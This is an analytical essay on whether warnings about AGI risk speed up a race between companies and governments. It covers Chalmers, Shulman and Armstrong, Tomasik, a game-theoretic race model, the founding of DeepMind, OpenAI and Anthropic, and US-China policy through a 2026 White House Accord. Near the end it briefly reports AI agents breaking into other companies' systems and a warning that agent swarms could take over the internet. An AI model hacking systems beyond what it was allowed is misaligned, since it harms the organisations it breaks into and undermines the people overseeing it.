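The best-known evidence of what states might do if they believed the warnings is a footnote in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). Chalmers argued that an intelligence explosion was likely unless something stopped it, and that people were most likely to stop it by deciding not to go ahead. Governments might use law, money or military force to prevent the research, though he doubted that this could work indefinitely. In the footnote, he reports discussing these questions with cadets and staff at West Point,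 the US Army's academy. Someone asked whether the military or another branch of the government might try to prevent human-level or superhuman AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race "once the potential consequences of an intelligence explosion are registered". By the officers' reasoning, superhuman AI would be risky for the United States, but far riskier if China built it.

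This discussion informally tested the premise that officials will build AGI if they believe in it. A military audience heard a serious account of the danger and predicted that its own government would carry on. But the evidence is thin, because Chalmers briefly summarizes one discussion and gives no count of how many people agreed, and cadets don't make policy. They were also predicting only whether the United States would stop by itself. Chalmers doesn't report anyone asking whether the United States and China might stop together, and an officer who thinks it foolish to stop alone could still welcome a treaty that both sides obeyed.

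The officers' comparison also assumes that an AI serves whoever builds it. If a superhuman AI would kill everyone no matter which country built it, a Chinese one would be no worse for Americans than an American one. Two warnings about AGI might therefore have opposite effects. Officials have a reason to hurry if they hear that whoever builds AGI will rule the world, but if they hear that the builder will lose control of it, they have a reason to stop and to make sure that rivals hear the same thing.

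One LessWrong user thought the West Point discussion was the most important part of a talk by Chalmers. The user predicted that if the idea of superhuman AI became more popular, people would think in terms of us against them, and politicians and the military might encourage researchers to build it as fast as possible to stop the Chinese from taking over. Another user pointed out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already funded a fair amount of AI research. That was true, but DARPA was paying for particular abilities such as machine vision, and the first user was worried about what would happen if the generals started wanting superhuman AI itself.

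### Why a lead might seem worth the danger

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, explained why a government might race even if it understood the risk. He started from the familiar objection that competition between countries would defeat AI regulation, much as it had often defeated attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He then asked how far the nuclear comparison holds.

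Shulman returned to the question with Stuart Armstrong in an extended abstract of April 2011. They worried that AI could cause a race by speeding up research. If AI systems could do the work of scientists and engineers much faster than people, a country with a lead of a few months could end up many generations of technology ahead. It might then be able to disarm even a rival with nuclear weapons. They did not think that AI weapons themselves would cause the race, because a country whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

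They noted that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American program and Britain had taken part in it. The United States never used its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, which would have taken a terrible war. If the gaps between countries were similar, the first to have an intelligence explosion could make its monopoly permanent with much smaller losses. Any government that distrusted its rivals, or wanted such a monopoly for itself, would have a strong incentive to push ahead.

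The incentive to be first would tend to outweigh caution because an accident with AGI would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mostly to one country. Each government would therefore take more risk than if it were responsible for the whole world. Shulman and Armstrong expected many chances to trade safety for speed. For example, giving AI systems more computing power would let them work faster but leave people unable to supervise them in detail.

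They added that the countries that thought the risk was lowest, or were most careless about it, would be most likely to take the lead. This makes warnings harder to justify, because a campaign that frightens nine governments out of ten may achieve little if the tenth has enough money and engineers to build AGI.

The history of nuclear weapons gives little guidance on whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. But their calculations showed that it almost certainly would not, so nobody had to choose between having the bomb and avoiding that catastrophe.

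Shulman and Armstrong concluded that countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from treaties on nuclear weapons, but would find an AI treaty harder to agree on. AI has many peaceful uses, and giving them up to avoid a distant and unfamiliar danger would be politically difficult. As with Joy's relinquishment, inspectors would have much less to look for than nuclear inspectors do. Other countries might also find it harder to punish cheating than under a nuclear treaty, because a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion could soon be too powerful.

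Shulman and Armstrong thought that a ban would require strong evidence of a very high risk in the near future, and somebody would have to show governments that evidence. In their analysis, a well-informed government has a reason to race but also a reason to want a treaty, so the analysis is not an argument for staying silent about the risk.

### Whether to mention the race at all

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, asked whether people should keep quiet about an AI race. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he guessed that governments would end up controlling AGI, because the US military would not leave such a dangerous technology to Google or Facebook. He therefore wanted donors to consider funding work on international cooperation. But when he raised the subject, a friend replied that governments might start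 the race earlier if they took the idea seriously, leaving less time for work on Friendly AI.

Tomasik took the objection seriously and quoted Chalmers's footnote in support of it. But he suggested that if talking about an AI race proved too dangerous, people could promote cooperation between countries without mentioning AI, since there are plenty of other reasons to want it.

His gut feeling was that talking was not very risky, and he gave five reasons:

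1. The basic idea is hard to contain, since superpowerful AI already appears in popular films.
2. Governments can't work out how to verify or restrict a technology unless they know what it is.
3. Governments that consider AGI decades in advance are more likely to cooperate, because they can see that there is time to negotiate before they lose much ground.
4. People who analyze military arms races don't usually worry about discussing them in public.
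5. A specific scenario makes a more persuasive case for global cooperation than a general wish for harmony.

The point about films does not fully answer the friend's worry about governments believing in AGI, because people don't believe everything they see in films. Tomasik himself saw a flaw in the point about analysts. Those who think such talk is dangerous would presumably avoid it, so he would never hear from them.

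The argument about negotiating early is much better, and it counts against doing research first and alerting governments later. Tomasik observed in 2013 that most AI research was public, so a country would give up little by waiting while others talked. A country that believes it is a year from AGI would give up a lot by waiting. If governments will hear about AGI eventually, it may be safest for them to hear while nobody knows how to build it.

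He also questioned whether a race between governments would be the worst outcome. Two governments can negotiate, but a dozen private developers might be unable to coordinate. A government that recognized the danger could also order the companies in its country to pause. But official interest might encourage those companies to hurry before the order came.

The 2012 LessWrong thread *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* was about a private race of this kind. Its opening post described a scenario in which investors put $450 million into AGI startups over ten years, enough to fund about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research. Any startup that showed apparent progress could then easily raise more. These investors would be responding to demonstrations and to each other, so keeping quiet about extinction could not prevent such a race. Tomasik's friend had a point only if governments were likely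 to matter more than companies.

Tomasik also posted the essay on LessWrong, where one reader asked whether he had just published an idea that he wasn't sure anyone should publish. He answered that he had first asked about it in two private conversations, and that the general view favored sharing it on the site. He wanted a more careful consensus before anybody took the idea to governments.

One of the other commenters on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power." Another thought governments might overlook AGI until it was too late for them to build it first, since most were still in the process of noticing the internet. If that seemed to be happening, the commenter wrote, "we should probably encourage it."

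The economist James Miller contributed passages from his book *Singularity Rising*, in which an American president explains a series of decisions to his generals. In one, the president would like the United States and China to monitor each other's AI programs, but he realizes that each side would show the other a fake program and keep the real one secret, so he orders the American program to go faster. In another, American experts tell the president that the Chinese AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. He fully believes them but can't find the laboratory, so he orders an attack on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs.

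Miller's scenarios depend heavily on how easy it is to hide an AI program. The Chinese program he imagines consists of twenty software engineers. Today's data centers are much easier to find than such a team, which makes them easier both to inspect and to bomb.

### Keeping AGI laughable

In 2017 a LessWrong user extended the argument by suggesting that ridicule might be useful. Most people associated AGI with the *Terminator* films and considered it "laughable, nerdy, and unrealistic". If they came to believe that it would let its first builder take over the world, the user argued, a race would start sooner. The user concluded that people who wanted more time for safety research should try to keep the subject from becoming mainstream, but was unsure about this because mainstream attention would also bring in researchers and government money.

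People who feared ridicule and the loss of scientists' respect wanted warnings about AI to be taken seriously, whereas this user hoped that generals would keep dismissing them. Someone who accepts both arguments would have to persuade professors without persuading defense ministries, even though some professors advise those ministries.

One reply called the argument incredibly weak, for three reasons. Public awareness would increase safety research more than it would start a race, because its effect on research was more direct. Campaigners were mainly spreading awareness of AI's risks, not its capabilities. And nobody knew whether informed leaders would race or cooperate. The second reason is doubtful, because it is so hard to warn people about the risks without also making them aware of the capabilities. But the third addresses the weakest part of the argument for silence, which is the assumption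 that informed leaders would race.

One user then wrote that scientists had campaigned against the nuclear arms race without preventing it, and that it slackened only because Russia could no longer sustain it. The critic answered that this was a single example. Other users compared warning the public about AI to shouting "fire" in a crowded theater, and feared that governments would use the panic as an excuse to take away freedoms, as they had done with terrorism and drugs. Another user asked whether LessWrong could change what most people thought of AI, and said the whole question was a fantasy if it could not.

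The user who had compared the warning to shouting "fire" suggested educating only AGI researchers about the risk, as the most extreme version of the policy. That would have been easier in 2005, when at most a few hundred people were trying to build AGI, than in 2017, when several of the world's richest companies were.

### A model of the race

All these discussions assumed that a race makes AGI less safe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a mathematical model to find out when it does and by how much.

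In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

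The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much speed as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

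Suppose that there are two teams, that µ and enmity are both 1, and that neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI is always safe. Now one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, which raises its chance of winning to 59.5%. Its AI would be safe only nine times in ten, but its chance of building a safe AI first rises from 50% to 53.6%, so it benefits from the cut. The other team's chance of winning falls to 40.5%, which gives it a reason to cut its own safety.

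The teams keep undercutting each other until both have a safety level of 0.5. A further cut would then lose as much through disasters as it gained through extra wins, so neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Although neither team has made a mistake, the chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's chance of building a safe AI has dropped from 50% to 25%.

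When *n* teams know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity (*e*) and rises with a larger µ.

Armstrong and colleagues then considered teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams choose lower safety levels than strong ones. In the two-team example, a team's safety level is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and the better of two random capabilities averages two-thirds. The winner's safety level therefore averages one-third, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead over the runner-up allows. With two teams, that lead averages one-third, which again gives a 67% chance of disaster.

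Setting µ to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The safest case is always the one in which nobody knows anything, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

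Extra teams don't always make disaster more likely. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### What a warning changes in the model

In the model, a warning could do harm in three ways. It could persuade another government to enter the race, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% in the example where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It could make rivals more hostile by convincing them that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. For two equally ignorant teams, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%. Or it could reveal how capable the teams are, a danger that Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard, meaning a risk from spreading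 true information.

The information in their model is about how good each team is at building AI, so their result is not an argument against talking about AI risk, though it is easy to misread as one. Saying that AGI might kill everyone does not reveal how capable any team is. But a campaigner who wanted to make the danger vivid might well reveal it by saying that a particular laboratory is two years from AGI. The model therefore suggests that explaining why AGI is dangerous is safer than publicizing who is ahead.

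In the model, every team also knows exactly how much risk it takes when it cuts corners. Two teams that had never heard of the danger would see no risk in dropping their precautions, so they would drop them all, and disaster would be certain. Warning them would reduce the risk to 50%. Even if the warning also drew in a third team, the risk would still fall to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this case, but informing people who don't know about the danger is a large part of the reason for warning anybody.

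The calculation only works if the ignorant teams would have built AGI anyway. If no government had planned to build it, a warning that led the first two to start would have created the race. So the model can support either warning people or staying silent, depending on whether ignorant teams are already racing.

The model leaves out much of what the argument for silence is about. It doesn't include dates, so it can't show what happens when a race starts ten years early and safety researchers have less time. Its teams can't sign a treaty or decide not to build AI. Their enmity is fixed from the start, so a warning about a common danger can't make them less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues recognized that people might do better than the equilibrium. They recommended building trust between countries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and suggested that friendlier teams could then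 make agreements to avoid a race to the bottom.

### Whether frightened states would bargain

In the two-team example, an agreement to take full precautions would double each team's chance of building a safe AI, from 25% to 50%. Even teams that think the other's success would be as bad as a disaster could therefore have a reason to negotiate.

It also shows why such agreements might fail. If one team keeps the agreement, the other does best by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.82. The cheating team's chance of building a safe AI rises only from 50% to 54%, but the honest team's falls to 33%. Because a team loses much more by being cheated than it gains by cheating, even a government that wanted to keep its word might refuse to sign without good inspections.

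At least one past warning led a government to build the weapon it described. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested in one. The United States eventually built the bomb, while Germany never came close. The case closely fits the argument for silence, except that Einstein's letter asked the government to stay in contact with physicists and help speed up their experiments, rather than to show restraint. Officials who received a warning about AGI together with a proposal for a treaty could pursue the treaty instead of joining a race.

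The record of arms control gives pessimists some support. Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and could achieve while the agreement lasted. Greenwood later thought the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles was more significant, but it also limited the use of a known technology rather than stopping the development of a new one. On the other side, Tomasik mentions the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

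Greenwood's finding concerns technologies that a government wanted. That makes it less discouraging here, because how much a government wants AGI depends on what it thinks AGI will do. According to an analysis of AI agreements in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Inspectors are useful only after each side decides it would be better off if everyone held back, and governments are unlikely to decide that if they have never heard of the danger.

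For *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), MIRI asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to study how governments had dealt with somewhat similar problems. His most detailed case was the 2008 financial crisis, though he relied on a single book for it. He found that important people had been overconfident and had neglected unlikely disasters. For example, when the regulator Brooksley Born warned about excessive borrowing, Larry Summers and other senior officials ignored her. Many also seem to have thought the problem was somebody else's job.

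MIRI considered this a small reason to worry that officials would handle AGI badly. It is also a reason to doubt that they would start a race as soon as somebody warned them, since officials who ignore a warning also ignore the part of it that makes AGI sound tempting.

Sinick looked more briefly at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American and Soviet leaders made many poor decisions, even though they had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war. He concluded that their conduct counts against trusting leaders with AGI if the chance of war was even 1%. He also read part of a book on the effort to protect the ozone layer, which may be a case of governments solving a global problem surprisingly quickly. MIRI warned readers not to draw confident conclusions from any of this, and none of these cases tests whether a warning would start a race.

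The aftermath of the missile crisis is more encouraging than the crisis itself. Within a year, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1968 they signed a treaty to limit the spread of the bomb. So two hostile governments did bargain after a bad scare. But they kept their own weapons and went on building more, and it took a very narrow escape from nuclear war to bring them to an agreement. A crisis over AGI might not leave governments a chance to learn from it.

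Some specialists in arms control agree with Tomasik that starting early helps. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and considers a complete ban on military uses unlikely, but it concludes from past cases that concrete steps taken now could improve the chances of restricting some of those uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have since drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. No government would sign such a treaty without first understanding why AGI might be dangerous.

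It is therefore far from certain that informed governments would race, but there is good reason to fear that governments will believe AI is powerful without believing it is dangerous. Anyone can see that AI is powerful by watching it work, and each improvement makes this more obvious, but nobody can demonstrate in advance that it will cause a catastrophe. An official who hears both claims may find the one about power much easier to believe, and a government that believes only that claim has a strong reason to race.

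## Whether warnings did speed up the race

By December 2026 several companies were openly trying to build AGI, and the American and Chinese governments each wanted its country to lead. This resembles what the early worriers feared, but that doesn't show that warnings caused it. They had mostly feared a race between governments, but companies started racing first. There is better evidence about the companies' motives than the governments', because a lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders has made many private emails public.

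### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg was close to the AI risk community. The Singularity Institute's Canadian arm had given him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

Warnings did not make DeepMind's founders want to build AGI. Legg had first worked on it for Ben Goertzel in about 2000, and he traces his belief that it was coming to a book by Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to it. Hassabis had been interested in AI since he was a teenage chess player and game designer. The AI risk community mainly helped them find money. Few investors in 2010 would have listened to a plan for AGI, but Peter Thiel already supported the Singularity Institute. Hassabis and Legg spoke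 at that year's Singularity Summit and met Thiel, who soon became their first large investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested.

Elon Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, and said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than make a profit. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had helped to alarm him about AI. Musk hoped that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge, but Hassabis pointed out that a hostile AI could follow people there.

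### A rival to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Musk had tried to buy the company to stop Google from acquiring it, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, also read Bostrom's book. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and asked governments to regulate the technology. He thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic.

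Three months later, Altman proposed building AI in a message to Musk dated 25 May 2015, which is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and decided the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and he promised to support all regulation. Musk replied that evening that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

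Altman's argument for building AGI depended on believing both that AI was dangerous and that nobody could stop it. Others had used the second belief as a reason not to campaign. Somebody who had read the same book but thought a halt was possible might have spent the money on lobbying for one.

Musk's later account agrees with the email about Google. He testified in April 2026 that OpenAI essentially came out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, so he had reasons to present its founding as an attempt to protect humanity, and the jury sided with Altman. The 2015 email is better evidence because Altman wrote it years before the two men fell out. The Standard's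 *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle* also describes fending off rivals such as Google as one of the founders' goals.

In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, their fellow OpenAI founder, that the company's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, but they thought the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him create one too. They were afraid of the wrong person controlling AGI, much as the officers at West Point had feared a foreign power controlling it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, OpenAI added a team to the race and may also have raised the enmity between teams. Yudkowsky thought it had, writing on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had blown up a "nascent spirit of cooperation".

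Much of the early money also came from people who were worried about AI. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years and received a seat on the board, which it hoped to use to make OpenAI more careful. OpenAI says it received about $130 million in donations in all, so these two donors supplied roughly half. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion.

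### How much credit Yudkowsky deserves

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

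Altman was needling a man who wanted his company shut down, so his claim that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI shouldn't be taken literally. It is hard to see how Yudkowsky could have done more than Geoffrey Hinton, whose students showed in 2012 that large neural networks worked. The claim about DeepMind is well supported, since Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference that brought DeepMind's founders to Thiel. The claim about OpenAI depends more on Altman's word. He mentions Google in his email and praises Bostrom in his blog post, but doesn't give Yudkowsky a decisive part in either. But Bostrom had been discussing these ideas with Yudkowsky since the 1990s, so Altman could have been influenced by Yudkowsky's arguments without knowing who first made them.

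### Anthropic and the end of restraint

Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led the company's first big investment round, of $124 million. Amodei said in a 2023 interview that the group had believed AI models would keep improving with more computing power, and that somebody also had to work on making them safe. Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models, and that a careful company among the leaders could set standards the others would have to match.

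That strategy has had some success. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its precautions to how dangerous its models had become, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within months. But the strategy also added a third strong competitor to the race, founded, like OpenAI, by people who took the warnings seriously.

The release of Claude shows how hard restraint was. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached an estimated hundred million users in about two months. Google's managers declared a "code red". When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Anthropic released Claude in March, saying that the gap between Claude and what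 the public could already use had narrowed. ChatGPT, a commercial product, had sped up the race, but OpenAI existed because its founders had been frightened of Google.

The best-documented way warnings sped up AGI was through private persuasion of rich technologists. Thiel met DeepMind's founders through a conference, Musk and Altman read a book, and they settled the rest by email and over dinner. No petition or mass campaign was involved. People who avoided campaigning because they feared a race still talked to investors and company founders, partly because they needed donations, and those investors and founders were the people best able to start an AI company.

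This doesn't show that a public campaign would have been safer, because there was hardly any public campaigning before 2023 to compare it with. A campaign might have alarmed the same billionaires, and some generals too. But it would also have reached people who couldn't build AGI themselves and had good reason to ask for limits on those who could.

### What moved China

China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017 that aimed to match the leading countries by 2020 and make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that a game of Go had deeply affected politicians. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, in March 2016, and it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player, in China in May 2017. The Obama administration had also published an AI strategy in October 2016,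 which gave Beijing a rival's plan to respond to.

Neither event was a warning about extinction. Chinese officials saw a foreign company do something impressive at a game that Chinese people care about, and they would have seen it even if nobody had talked about AI risk. The warnings may still have contributed indirectly, since Thiel and Musk had helped fund DeepMind. The planners also called for laws, ethical rules and a system for evaluating AI's safety, though they were thinking mostly of jobs, privacy and social order.

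### What moved Washington

The first big American move against China in AI came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and officials gave China's military as the reason.

Warnings had their clearest effect on governments in 2023, mainly on safety policy. In October, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about, which supports Tomasik's point about films. In November, Britain held a summit at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute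 to test advanced models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the British institute has continued to test new models.

The event that looks most like what people had feared came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, as MeriTalk quotes it, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The commission was taking seriously an idea that most officials had ignored ten years earlier.

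Rivalry with China seems to have influenced the commission far more than any warning about AI. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the proposal came amid growing competition with China and included no specific investment strategy. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The following February, Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in the White House or Congress in regulating AI.

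Some people in AI safety suspected that *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was another influence. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI until it fired him, published the essay in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and expected the US government to take over AGI development around then. He warned that people might lose control of superintelligence. He also argued that the United States had to stay well ahead of China, partly so that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety.

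Aschenbrenner's essay is the best example of a warning that could draw a state into a race, because a reader who believed all of it would want to race. Its effect on the commission is harder to establish. The commission made its recommendation five months later and also invoked the Manhattan Project, but that is an obvious comparison for any crash program, and Altman had used it in 2015. Officials who already saw China as the main threat had enough reason to compete with it without a former safety researcher's warning.

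His influence on how people think about a national project is clearer. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, describe a future in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. They say they based it on scenarios by Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both came out of AI safety. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control and of war as high in that future. But they don't think silence would keep governments out. They expect officials to become more involved anyway as AI becomes important to armies and economies.

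Others warned against a national race. Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought China would see an American Manhattan Project as a bid for permanent dominance and would try to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. They expected such threats to deter any country from rushing ahead alone. Barnett and Scher worry that this deterrence works only while each country can see what the others are building. Hendrycks, Schmidt, and Wang still wanted the United States to compete by making more of its own chips. Within months, Wang moved to Meta to lead its new superintelligence laboratory.

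In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), cites "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The program's stated aim is scientific discovery, not AGI, so it is not the one the commission had asked for. Trump had also had a shock more recent than any essay when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that nearly matched the best American ones. He called it a wake-up call for American industry.

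### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies gave the kind of warning that people had once imagined would lead a government to race. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking companies to slow down. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Musk and Altman agreed. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination.

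Two days later Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. He said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even before Amodei's essay, Trump believed in AI's power but not in its danger. The warning failed to slow him down, but that does not mean it sped him up.

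Rivalry also made the warning less credible abroad. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media described the proposed slowdown as an American strategy to contain China. Each side could dismiss the same proposal as a trick to help the other. The early worriers paid little attention to this possibility because they mostly asked what leaders would do if they believed a warning.

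The warnings did get the subject discussed. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) credits concern about catastrophic risk with putting AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping that month. Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), which found that even Xi was more concerned than Trump. After the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite some progress there, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

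But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over the most advanced models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into systems.
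2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies later agreed, on 3 December, to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

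Accidents probably did more than arguments to produce this agreement. Mascellino links the passage about hacking to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Trump had brushed off Amodei's argument two weeks before signing. Public opinion may have helped too. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% of the electorate wanted to slow AI down for safety even if China got ahead, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence.

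The accord is also meant to help the companies move quickly. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) describes it as part of a bet that Washington can clear the way for AI and let companies police themselves, with the goal of dominance over China. Trump had been pursuing that goal for years, though, so the accord added some precautions to a race that was already under way.

### Whether the race would have happened anyway

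Most of the technical progress behind today's AI had nothing to do with fear of it. After Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest in 2012, they auctioned their tiny company. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind bid, and Google won with $44 million. All the bidders except DeepMind were large companies that wanted better products. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design nearly all large language models use. Even without the warnings, somebody would very likely have tried making transformers bigger, because bigger networks had kept working better.

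OpenAI did it first on a large scale, and then released the result to the public. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but held it back, in part because it might embarrass the company. Without OpenAI, the public might have waited longer for a chatbot as good as ChatGPT, and investors would have had less reason to hurry. Nobody knows whether the delay would have been six months or five years. Even a year would matter a lot to someone who thinks safety research is running out of time. But some of that year would have been less useful for research, because researchers could not have studied the flaws of large language models before anyone had built them.

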